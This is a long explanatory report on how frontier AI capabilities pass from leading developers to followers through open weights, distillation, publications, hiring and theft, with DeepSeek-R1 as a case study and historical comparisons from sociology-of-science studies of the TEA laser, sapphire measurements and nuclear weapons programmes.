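# How quickly frontier AI capabilities spread through imitation, distillation and tacit knowledge

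## How an AI capability gets from one developer to another

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. When one developer, the leader, reaches a new level of capability, others, the followers, usually reach it some months later, even if the leader has kept its code and data secret. How followers catch up matters for decisions about whether to restrict chips or access to models, and for safety plans that depend on a careful developer staying ahead.

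### How a frontier model is made

Most frontier models are large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training sets the weights in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. Commercial developers publish little about these stages, but the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi publishes nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team's report on six models, describes the training of the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, from start to finish.

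Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power, or compute. The model practises predicting the next token in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, which for K2 came to 15.1 trillion tokens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, says this stage usually takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The K2 team then ran a shorter "mid-training" on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, which also increased the length of document the model can handle from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

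In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The score may reflect human preferences or come from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, but the K2 team began with reinforcement learning. They trained a separate specialist for each of five areas, such as search and scientific reasoning, merged the five sets of weights into one model, and then used supervised fine-tuning to repair the gaps that testing had exposed. Throughout the process, developers test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, and use the results to adjust later stages.

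Developing a model leaves the developer with much more than the finished weights. Pretraining leaves a cleaned data set, the software that kept thousands of chips working together, and staff who remember which trial runs failed. The K2 team, for example, chose its learning rates and data mix through small experiments before the main run. Fine-tuning leaves collections of model answers, and reinforcement learning leaves problem sets, answer-checking programs and simulated workplaces for the model to practise in. Testing leaves scores, some of which go into a public report. Some of what the staff know is explicit knowledge, set out in papers, code or instructions. The rest is tacit knowledge, which they use in their work but have not written down, or cannot.

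A model's weights contain the result of that work but not the reasons behind it, which are expensive to discover. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI that took about 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, at a rental value of $2.75 million. The base model took about 47 of those days, and everything after it took nine. But the team had already settled on a training recipe, and the figure leaves out the research that might have changed it. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from the leaders has not removed the need for their own research.

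### Six routes

The simplest way to get a capability is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and modify. The copy is exact, down to abilities that nobody has documented, and the recipient needs only the chips to run it. Improving the model also takes data and training skill, though much less of either than starting from nothing. Bikel (2026), in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, started from an open model with 744 billion parameters and trained it further on a compact set of machine-generated records of multi-step tasks. Bikel writes that developers once took on the whole pipeline to get a strong model, but that post-training someone else's is now often enough. A download seldom includes the training data or a record of the decisions behind the model, so it gives the recipient little help in making the model's successor. Ettinger and colleagues reserve the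 term "fully open" for releases that include the data, the code and the intermediate versions.

Most leading American models are closed, so customers can only exchange text with them through an app or an API (a connection for other software). A follower can still put many questions to such a model, save the answers and train its own model on them. This is commonly called distillation, with the leader's model as the teacher and the follower's as the student. In the narrow technical sense, distillation means training the student to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, an Olmo 3 author, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs do not expose the information this requires. The follower gets only the teacher's text, not the workings that produced it. It must supply well-chosen questions,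 a way to filter the answers and a base model good enough to learn from them. It must also run its own reinforcement learning, because that method needs attempts made by the student itself.

A developer that rebuilds a capability from publications gets the ideas its rival chose to print, and the code if it was released. It has to rediscover everything else, including the settings that make the method work. There is less to rediscover in a settled field. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports on leading image generators, finds the same four training stages in each, and concludes that a new laboratory no longer has to discover a recipe, only execute it well. Executing it well may still take a lot of work. Followers can also manage with much less than a full report. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google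 DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came fairly close to matching it within seven months, scoring about 80 against its 90 on a measure of accuracy. Even when a developer releases a product without a paper, rivals learn that the capability is possible.

A researcher who changes employer brings memory and judgement, including tacit knowledge that isn't published, but not an exact copy of the former employer's work. The new employer has to provide the compute, the data and colleagues who can use the advice. Researchers move both to and from the leading developers. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for prices.

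Stealing a model's weights would give the thief an exact working copy, as a download does. Stolen source code or training plans would be unusually complete explicit knowledge, but the thief would still need engineers and chips to use them. American commentators often stretch the word "theft" to cover distillation; Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, refers in Just Security to "theft via distillation". The two are worth distinguishing because a distiller gets only text from the model, not the model itself.

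Lastly, a follower may develop the same capability independently. Two teams that have read the same earlier papers and own similar equipment will sometimes arrive at the same idea. From outside, this looks much like rebuilding, because the second team has usually seen the first team's announcement by the time it publishes.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and after

A single capability can travel by several of these routes at once, and long step-by-step reasoning is the best-documented case. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes out a long "chain of thought" before it answers, trying approaches, catching errors and going back. It solved 74% of that year's problems on the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement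 learning and that scores rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer, but it did not disclose the algorithm or the data. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

Four months later DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), together with the model's weights.

| Date | Model | AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | What outsiders could get |
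|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 44.6% | use of the model, summaries of its reasoning |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI), announced only | 74.4% | the scores |
| December 2024 | o1, later version | 79.2% | use of the model, summaries of its reasoning |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | weights, full reasoning, a detailed account of the method |
| December 2025 | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 80.6% | weights, data, code, training logs |

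Each developer measured its own models, so differences of a point mean little. DeepSeek's web data ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME, and its filter for leaked test questions could not catch paraphrases, so R1 may have seen versions of the questions in training. But R1 also scored 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date, against 67.6% for o1-mini, the smaller version of o1. R1 matched o1 in reasoning but not in factual recall, where it answered 30% of test questions correctly and o1 answered 47%.

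DeepSeek's method is simple enough to set out. It began with its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and an algorithm that its own researchers had published in 2024. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each one a reward *r*, which for a mathematics problem is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong (a smaller matter of formatting aside). Each answer then gets an "advantage", its reward compared with the rest of the group:

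*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the model's 16 answers to a question are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so a supply of suitably hard questions is very important. After 10,400 of these training steps, the model's AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any worked reasoning to imitate.

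That model, R1-Zero, mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 further examples and finished with more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek puts the cost of chip time for all this, including R1-Zero, at $294,000. The figure excludes the base model, whose training run DeepSeek had priced at $5.576 million, and earlier trials on a smaller model.

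DeepSeek, like every other competitor, could learn from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept working with more compute. It used its own algorithm, base model and chips. Whether it also trained on OpenAI's outputs is disputed. OpenAI accused it of extracting the hidden reasoning, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" of distillation. DeepSeek says the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have learned from them indirectly, but that it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pretraining. This denial covers only that phase. The R1-Zero result is better evidence for DeepSeek, because the reward depended on final answers and the model produced every chain of thought itself, though its base model had been trained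 on those web pages.

Later followers had much more to work with, because they could download R1, read its reasoning in full, train other models on its answers (as DeepSeek did with several smaller open models) and follow its published training method. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model on machine-written reasoning and then ran its own reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) rates as competitive with the best closed systems.

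### Lag, gap and the open questions

A follower's distance behind the leader can be measured in time or in capability. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between their measured capabilities on a given date. If the leader improves at a steady rate, the gap is roughly that rate multiplied by the lag. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models four months, or 8 points, behind closed models in the first months of 2026. The points are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. These figures imply that the frontier was moving at about two points a month. If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, the gap will widen.

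The measured lag also depends on the starting date. R1 came four months after OpenAI announced o1, but only about a month after the December version it matched. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer than either figure.

Judging by benchmarks, a developer's lead lasts a matter of months. Others argue that followers tune their models to the benchmarks, so their scores understate how far behind they are in real use.

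Observers agree less about what ends a lead. US security agencies blame copying. In a joint advisory reported by CyberScoop, they wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. Lambert and Epoch AI give more weight to the followers' own skill and compute, and Epoch AI thinks compute is the largest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Researchers who study older technologies would add that know-how moves mainly with people, so papers and outputs are of little use to a follower that lacks absorptive capacity, meaning the existing skill and equipment needed to use what it learns.

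People disagree about whether safety spreads along with capability. In an April 2026 memorandum, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distillation lets copiers deliberately strip out a model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring intended to keep it from causing or assisting harm (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). A more hopeful view is that the new model learns the original's caution along with its skills. Others expect safety methods to spread as any published technique does, but only to developers willing to pay to use them.

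## The case that know-how resists copying

Since the 1970s, sociologists who study laboratories have argued that even a detailed written description of a technique is seldom enough for an outsider to reproduce it. If they are right, a leading lab can publish a good deal and still stay ahead for some time, and a follower may learn more from hiring one experienced person than from reading many papers. Their best evidence comes from studies of a laser, a sapphire crystal and the atomic bomb.

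### Polanyi's idea and Collins's three kinds

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) summarises his argument that scientists can never fully explain what they did in an experiment, because the work rests on many judgements whose grounds they cannot state. Taber mentions Robert Millikan, who measured the charge on the electron and discarded many runs of data without giving any substantive reason. His judgement was apparently sound, since keeping all the data would have given a figure much further from the modern value. Trained instinct can also fail. After the announcement of cold fusion, many laboratories reported repeating the result, and most later withdrew their reports.

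Some tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, and some can't be written down at all. The British sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes between them by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the 2010 book Taber was reviewing.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because the person who has it wants to keep it secret or doesn't realise that others need it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, like the sequence of muscle movements in walking, which a walker could not describe. Collective tacit knowledge, which matters most to Collins, is an understanding of what a social situation requires. He thinks it resides in a society and that individuals draw on it by taking part.

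Taber doubts this scheme. He sees no point in calling relational knowledge tacit, because he thinks that when one person knows something another has never heard, the first person's knowledge is explicit and the second is simply ignorant. He also suspects that if people can read social cues, someone could in principle write down the rules and program them into a machine. Whoever is right, the three kinds of knowledge have different consequences for copying. A follower can get relational knowledge by asking the right question or waiting for someone to publish a fuller account. Somatic skill takes practice, unless a machine can do the job another way. Only collective knowledge would require the follower to join the leader's community or build one like it. A follower who tries to copy from papers and fails can't tell from the failure alone which kind was missing.

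### Seven laboratories and a cheap laser

Collins had come to the subject much earlier, by studying a laser. In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted more power from gas lasers. This required higher pressure, at which the current tended to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem by firing pulses too short for an arc to form across the laser's axis instead of along it. Its Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure laser, or TEA laser, first worked in early 1968. The Canadians kept it classified until they announced it in early 1970.

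Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, describes the TEA laser, a device that looks easy to copy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, most of it for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had built one before could build the original "pin-bar" design in a few days. The later "double discharge" design might take several weeks because of the machining. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or did not. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, inspected the apparatus, and then visited the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

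None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. Scientists learned little from the literature beyond who had done what. Laboratories succeeded after their staff visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or after someone spent a long period there. Collins traced twelve of these transfers, and four involved an extended stay, for instance by a visiting fellow or a student. His informants also described two attempts to learn second-hand, from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

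Sometimes a laboratory lacked only a small piece of knowledge, such as how precisely a part had to be made. For one version of the double-discharge laser, the source laboratory passed on equations for the curved surface of the electrodes and left the impression that the shape had to be extremely accurate. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely. Collins reckons that comparing notes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

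Often the source laboratory could not have passed on such information, because its own staff did not know which parts mattered. An Origin scientist needed long experience to see that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of a transformer, which builders had thought insignificant. One developer told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. A British group outside the seven built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

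Other obstacles were deliberate. Scientists wrote the early papers to claim priority and held back detail. An Origin scientist said that an article always proves you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. The universities saw one another as competitors and hardly cooperated, even after Collins told them who else was working on the laser. They turned instead to a large government laboratory, "Grimbledon" in his account, which had the least to fear from them. So the papers failed partly because they left out relational knowledge that a more generous author could have supplied. A later article in *Review of Scientific Instruments* did supply scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. When an American laboratory set out to follow that article, it first telephoned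 the authors to check the tolerances. Collins published before anyone knew whether the attempt would succeed.

Collins does not say that building the laser from publications is impossible, and he notes that a laboratory might even reinvent it without reading anything. In a footnote he adds that Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a double-discharge laser, though the simpler pin-bar idea seems not to have occurred to them. Origin's lead on that design over strong laboratories already working on the same problem was therefore months at most, whatever its papers left out. Collins also concedes that he chose a case that suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and so much of the skill was visible in the apparatus.

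### A measurement that took twenty years to repeat

Struck objects ring, and the quality factor, or Q, expresses how slowly the ringing dies away. For an object that vibrates *f* times a second, and whose vibration takes *τ* seconds to shrink to 37% of its starting size,

*Q* = π × *f* × *τ*

Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q because they add less noise. From about 1980, a team under Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. The small crystals they tested vibrate about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 400 million means that the ringing takes about 53 minutes to fade to 37%. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, equivalent to less than seven minutes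 of ringing, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had all tried.

To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and watches the vibration fade. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is. In the summer of 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, "Checkhov" in Collins's account, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither week produced a high reading. The Glasgow physicists spent three more weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left them, hung it in twenty different ways, and got no higher than about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal had never been as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. After a further week of work the group measured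 more than 100 million, and one of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Much of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group could be written on a page. He hung the crystal from a very short thread, which made it less likely that thread and crystal would vibrate in sympathy. He used fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire they had used. For exploratory runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping. Other lessons were harder to put into words. The thread needed a trace of grease, and too much or too little spoiled the reading. Checkhov would run the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the group discovered that only some people's skin produced the right grease. He was also far more patient than they were. He would keep making tiny adjustments for days, when they would have believed a low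 figure that came up several times in a morning.

The Glasgow group carried on through months of failure because they trusted the Russian figures. A few days in Moscow had persuaded them that the figures were real, although they had not seen a high reading there. Collins compares this to learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who thought it took one minute to learn would fall off a few times and conclude that nobody could ride one. He proposes that authors report how many attempts a result first took and how many it still takes, which would add only a few lines to a paper.

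The twenty-year delay overstates how long tacit knowledge alone can hold back copying. Collins considers tacit knowledge only partly responsible. The Cold War kept Russian and Western physicists apart, some in the West suspected that the Russians had special crystals, and Western groups had been trying for some years but not for all twenty. In July 1999 an Australian group mentioned that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire. Once the Moscow and Glasgow physicists began working side by side, the Glasgow group learned the technique within a year, after about three weeks of joint work.

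Such skills do not stay tacit for ever. Collins describes how people reveal their tricks, better science explains habits that nobody had noticed, a skill spreads through a whole community, and someone eventually builds apparatus that makes it unnecessary. Attempts at copying can speed this up. *Replication after Collins* (2025), an ethnography of psychologists who repeat earlier experiments, reports that replication makes them reflect on how skill, judgement and feeling contribute to a result.

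### The atomic bomb

Governments have tried very hard to copy the atomic bomb, perhaps much harder than anyone tried to copy a laser or reproduce a reading from a crystal. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that written knowledge was not enough even for the bomb, drawing on histories of the national programmes and their own interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

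The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 expected its work to be simple once other people had produced the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy. The first plan was for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physics available at the start was largely sound, but the laboratory still had to work out how to cast, shape, time and assemble components that had never existed before. This took specialists from many trades in one large organisation.

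In the late 1980s, nuclear weapon designers had access to the world's fastest computers but still described their work as partly an art. Their programs had up to a million lines of code, yet they considered a prediction pretty good if a bomb's measured power came within 25% of it. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and could not. A newcomer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful, and the United States had only about fifty to seventy fully experienced designers. Some of these designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to say that the work required judgement that only testing could train. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs, denied the role of tacit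 knowledge.

Histories of later nuclear programmes offer a rougher test of whether diagrams and descriptions are enough to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology suggests that countries that had such material took longer than the Americans, who had none. If the material were sufficient, those countries should have been faster.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Staff with experience of an earlier bomb | Tried to copy an earlier design |
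|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | no | yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no | no evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | no | no evidence of it |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, was already working on his own design but thought it safer to copy one that worked. He asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

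Britain's atomic bomb project had experienced people as well as documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war some of them helped write a manual from memory. But they had not worked on every part of the bomb, and they sometimes knew what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it. The project took five years and produced a bomb that differed from the one it set out to copy. This is evidence against the view that a few good hires are enough, though MacKenzie and Spinardi also blame Britain's smaller resources and other government bodies that were slow to release skilled staff.

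MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the comparison has a serious weakness. Every country in the table was also producing its own fissile material, a huge industrial task, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Some of their other facts fit the theory poorly. As far as they could establish, every later country's first test succeeded. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also took less time than the Americans had, so MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters most for the first bomb. Pakistan's experience fits their argument better. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a complete design that had already worked in a test, and Pakistan still needed several years to master the method of setting it off.

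### Whether a technology can be forgotten

If making nuclear weapons depends on skills that people hold, those skills can be lost when the people die. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore argue that the world could, in a qualified sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Libraries would preserve the physics and the drawings. But if design and testing stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody would have the experience needed to use that information, and a state that wanted the bomb would have to go through something like the original invention.

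The pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958 is a small precedent for the loss of know-how. Over three years some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their calculations more. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected stockpiled weapons.

The argument needs considerable qualification. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, the nuclear power industry and makers of conventional explosives would keep many of the relevant skills alive, and a crude weapon might not need so elaborate a programme. The remaining claim is that the need for tacit knowledge would slow reinvention, and MacKenzie and Spinardi hope that other countries would notice the work before it was complete. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their version for newspaper readers, points out that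 American intelligence could follow even South Africa's small, covert programme. The idea has lasted, and *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) also draws on the sociology of science and technology to ask what would make disarmament difficult to reverse.

Weapons knowledge is spread over many specialties, so it may also change more than it disappears. The retirement of a few dozen designers could change what a laboratory can do without reducing its knowledge to what was known in 1942. Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence supports this, since they describe judgement as something a laboratory exercises collectively, through review by colleagues, and list several civilian trades that share its skills. All of these would have to decay together for the knowledge to be lost completely. Partial loss seems more plausible, and the surprise after the testing pause looks like an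 example.

The record of espionage raises a different objection. Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, and states do not usually go to such trouble for documents they cannot use. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured the Soviets that it was not a trick. The United States also published an official history, the Smyth Report, within days of bombing Hiroshima. According to the historian Michael Gordin, Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Knowing that plutonium worked, and in which kind of bomb, let the Soviet programme concentrate on one route, whereas the Americans had pursued several at once. Spying most likely sped up the Soviet bomb, although the country could have built one within a few years without it. Khariton may have understated the help he received, since he had reason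 to do so as the leader of a national project. Even so, his complaint is compatible with the spies' success, because the stolen papers spared his team a good deal of searching but much less of the work of making the bomb.

Designing a nuclear weapon has turned out to need less guidance than the interviews with veteran designers suggest. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California ran a secret exercise, the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design a credible one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the three young researchers chosen for it succeeded. Their success limits how much importance one can give to designers' judgement, which matters most for the compact modern weapons that MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had worked on. It doesn't affect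 the evidence about manufacture, because the three did not have to build anything.

### Whether new tools remove the need for skill

A similar argument is going on about biological weapons. Since the 1980s analysts have warned that one new tool after another, from DNA synthesis to the gene-editing method CRISPR and now AI, would let untrained people do what once took experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, disputes this using Soviet experience. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon from these, so scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, conditions and skills took another three years. Reaching production took five years, and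 the resulting weapon differed from the original.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, stresses that teams have knowledge that no single member has, and that it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some of it also lies in how the work is organised. A programme that recruits one expert therefore gets only that person's share. Most covert programmes make the problem worse, because the secrecy that protects them also prevents their staff from learning from one another.

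People who expect AI to change this say that it can give step-by-step instructions and help users troubleshoot. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice cannot tell when the advice is wrong, and that even perfect instructions are only explicit knowledge, which somebody has to carry out by hand and adapt to local conditions. She accepts that AI can help experts diagnose problems. More accurate instructions will weaken her objection about mistakes, but not the one about manual skill and local conditions.

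Technology has removed the need for skill before. Computers now do calculations that occupied rooms full of people at Los Alamos, and Collins counts ready-made apparatus among the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. The dispute is about how much of a long process any one tool takes over. MacKenzie and Spinardi examined Iraq, which from the mid-1970s bought specialised equipment from Western companies, obtained relevant computer programs and searched the published literature thoroughly. It still had no bomb by 1991, which they attribute largely to a shortage of skilled people. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 complicates this evidence, because it forced Iraq onto a harder route to fissile material. Stepnogorsk and Iraq were also large state projects with ambitious aims, so they are weaker evidence about a small group that wants much less, though such a group would also start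 with far fewer skills.

### What the view predicts for any technology

The tacit-knowledge view can be tested on any technique. If it is right, followers who have only publications should mostly fail, or take about as long as the leader did, even if the publications are detailed and honest. Those who succeed should end up with a version that differs from the original in ways they did not intend. If well-equipped strangers in some field regularly reproduce new results from papers within weeks, either the view is wrong about that field or the field has already turned its skills into routine.

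Meeting people who have done the work should help where documents have not. A long stay should help more than a short visit, and someone who has read everything about a technique but never practised it should be of little use as a teacher. The British experience with the atomic bomb suggests that recruits bring only the parts of the work they did themselves, so a follower may have to hire several members of a team to get what it knew.

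Prior skill should shorten the delay. In the TEA-laser study, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise, and Grimbledon, the strongest of the seven British laboratories, was only months behind on the double-discharge design. This ability to use existing expertise to learn from others' work, called absorptive capacity, is one reason copying is hard to tell from independent development.

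An announcement of success should also help followers, even without technical detail, because it shows that the result is possible. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the British test of 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. The Glasgow physicists persevered because they were sure that the Russian readings were real. A leader can hardly avoid revealing that a result is possible unless it keeps its success secret.

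The barrier to copying should be highest for the newest techniques and fall as they age. A follower that stays a year or so behind always works with methods that have had a year to become easier, so the view that know-how resists copying is compatible with a short, steady lag as well as a long one.

How far this argument applies to AI laboratories depends on how much of their work is still not written down. Even where it applies, it concerns only the ability to make something. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves observe that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, so a lack of know-how makes it harder to build a model's successor but not to download the model's weights.

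## Two explanations of why followers stay close: copying, and their own skill and compute

Western physicists took about twenty years to match the Russian sapphire readings, and Britain took five years to build a bomb that some of its own scientists had already worked on. Followers in AI usually take months. One explanation is that AI is unusually easy to copy, so followers can rely on the leader's work. The other is that the followers are strong developers themselves, with good researchers and many chips, and would reach most capabilities soon after the leader even if they copied nothing. If copying keeps followers close, leaders could widen their lead by guarding their models' outputs. If skill and compute keep them close, guarding outputs would slow followers little, and restrictions on chips would matter more.

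### The case for copying

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the boldest version of this case in September 2026, calling distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy. Their joint advisory names six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from American models and that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company extracted.

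The agencies infer the importance of the campaigns from their scale and sophistication. That is reasonable, since companies seldom put so much effort into something that doesn't help them, but the advisory's account of the campaigns gives no figure for how much any model improved. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but those two came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 came out in January. Their outputs may have improved later versions, but they can't explain how DeepSeek matched o1 at the start of the year. GPT-4o, which is also on the list, was available in time.

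Followers can copy a leader's ideas as well as distil its models. A leader has to try many ideas, and most of them fail. If it tries ten approaches of equal cost and one works, it pays for all ten, but a rival that learns which one worked pays only for that one. Even an announcement without technical details narrows the search. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon broke four minutes once Roger Bannister had shown it was possible. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1.

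Software is also easier to copy than apparatus. A laboratory that wanted a TEA laser had to machine the electrodes and get them to work, whereas a follower that wants a model's answers receives them intact, as text it can use in training. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compare distillation to a restaurant owner ordering a rival's best dish hundreds of times until he has worked out the recipe. They point out that a follower can also have the leader's model clean and grade data it already owns, or rank pairs of answers for use in reinforcement learning. Much of this work would otherwise require expensive human labor.

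OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $18 billion on compute for research and development between 2024 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Wildeford and Bearman. A follower that trains on the outputs of the resulting models gets some of the benefit without paying for that compute. The benefit may also compound, because a better model helps its owner write code and run experiments for the next one.

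### What imitation costs in other industries

Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes the first study of how much money and time imitators save, which he and his colleagues published in 1981. They collected figures on 48 new products from American companies that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating companies supplied detailed estimates for the other 14. The cost of imitation included everything from research to building the plant and launching the product, as well as any work to get round a patent. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the launch.

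On average, imitators spent 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long, but their costs varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator spent either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator did. For about one product in seven, the imitator spent at least as much as the innovator.

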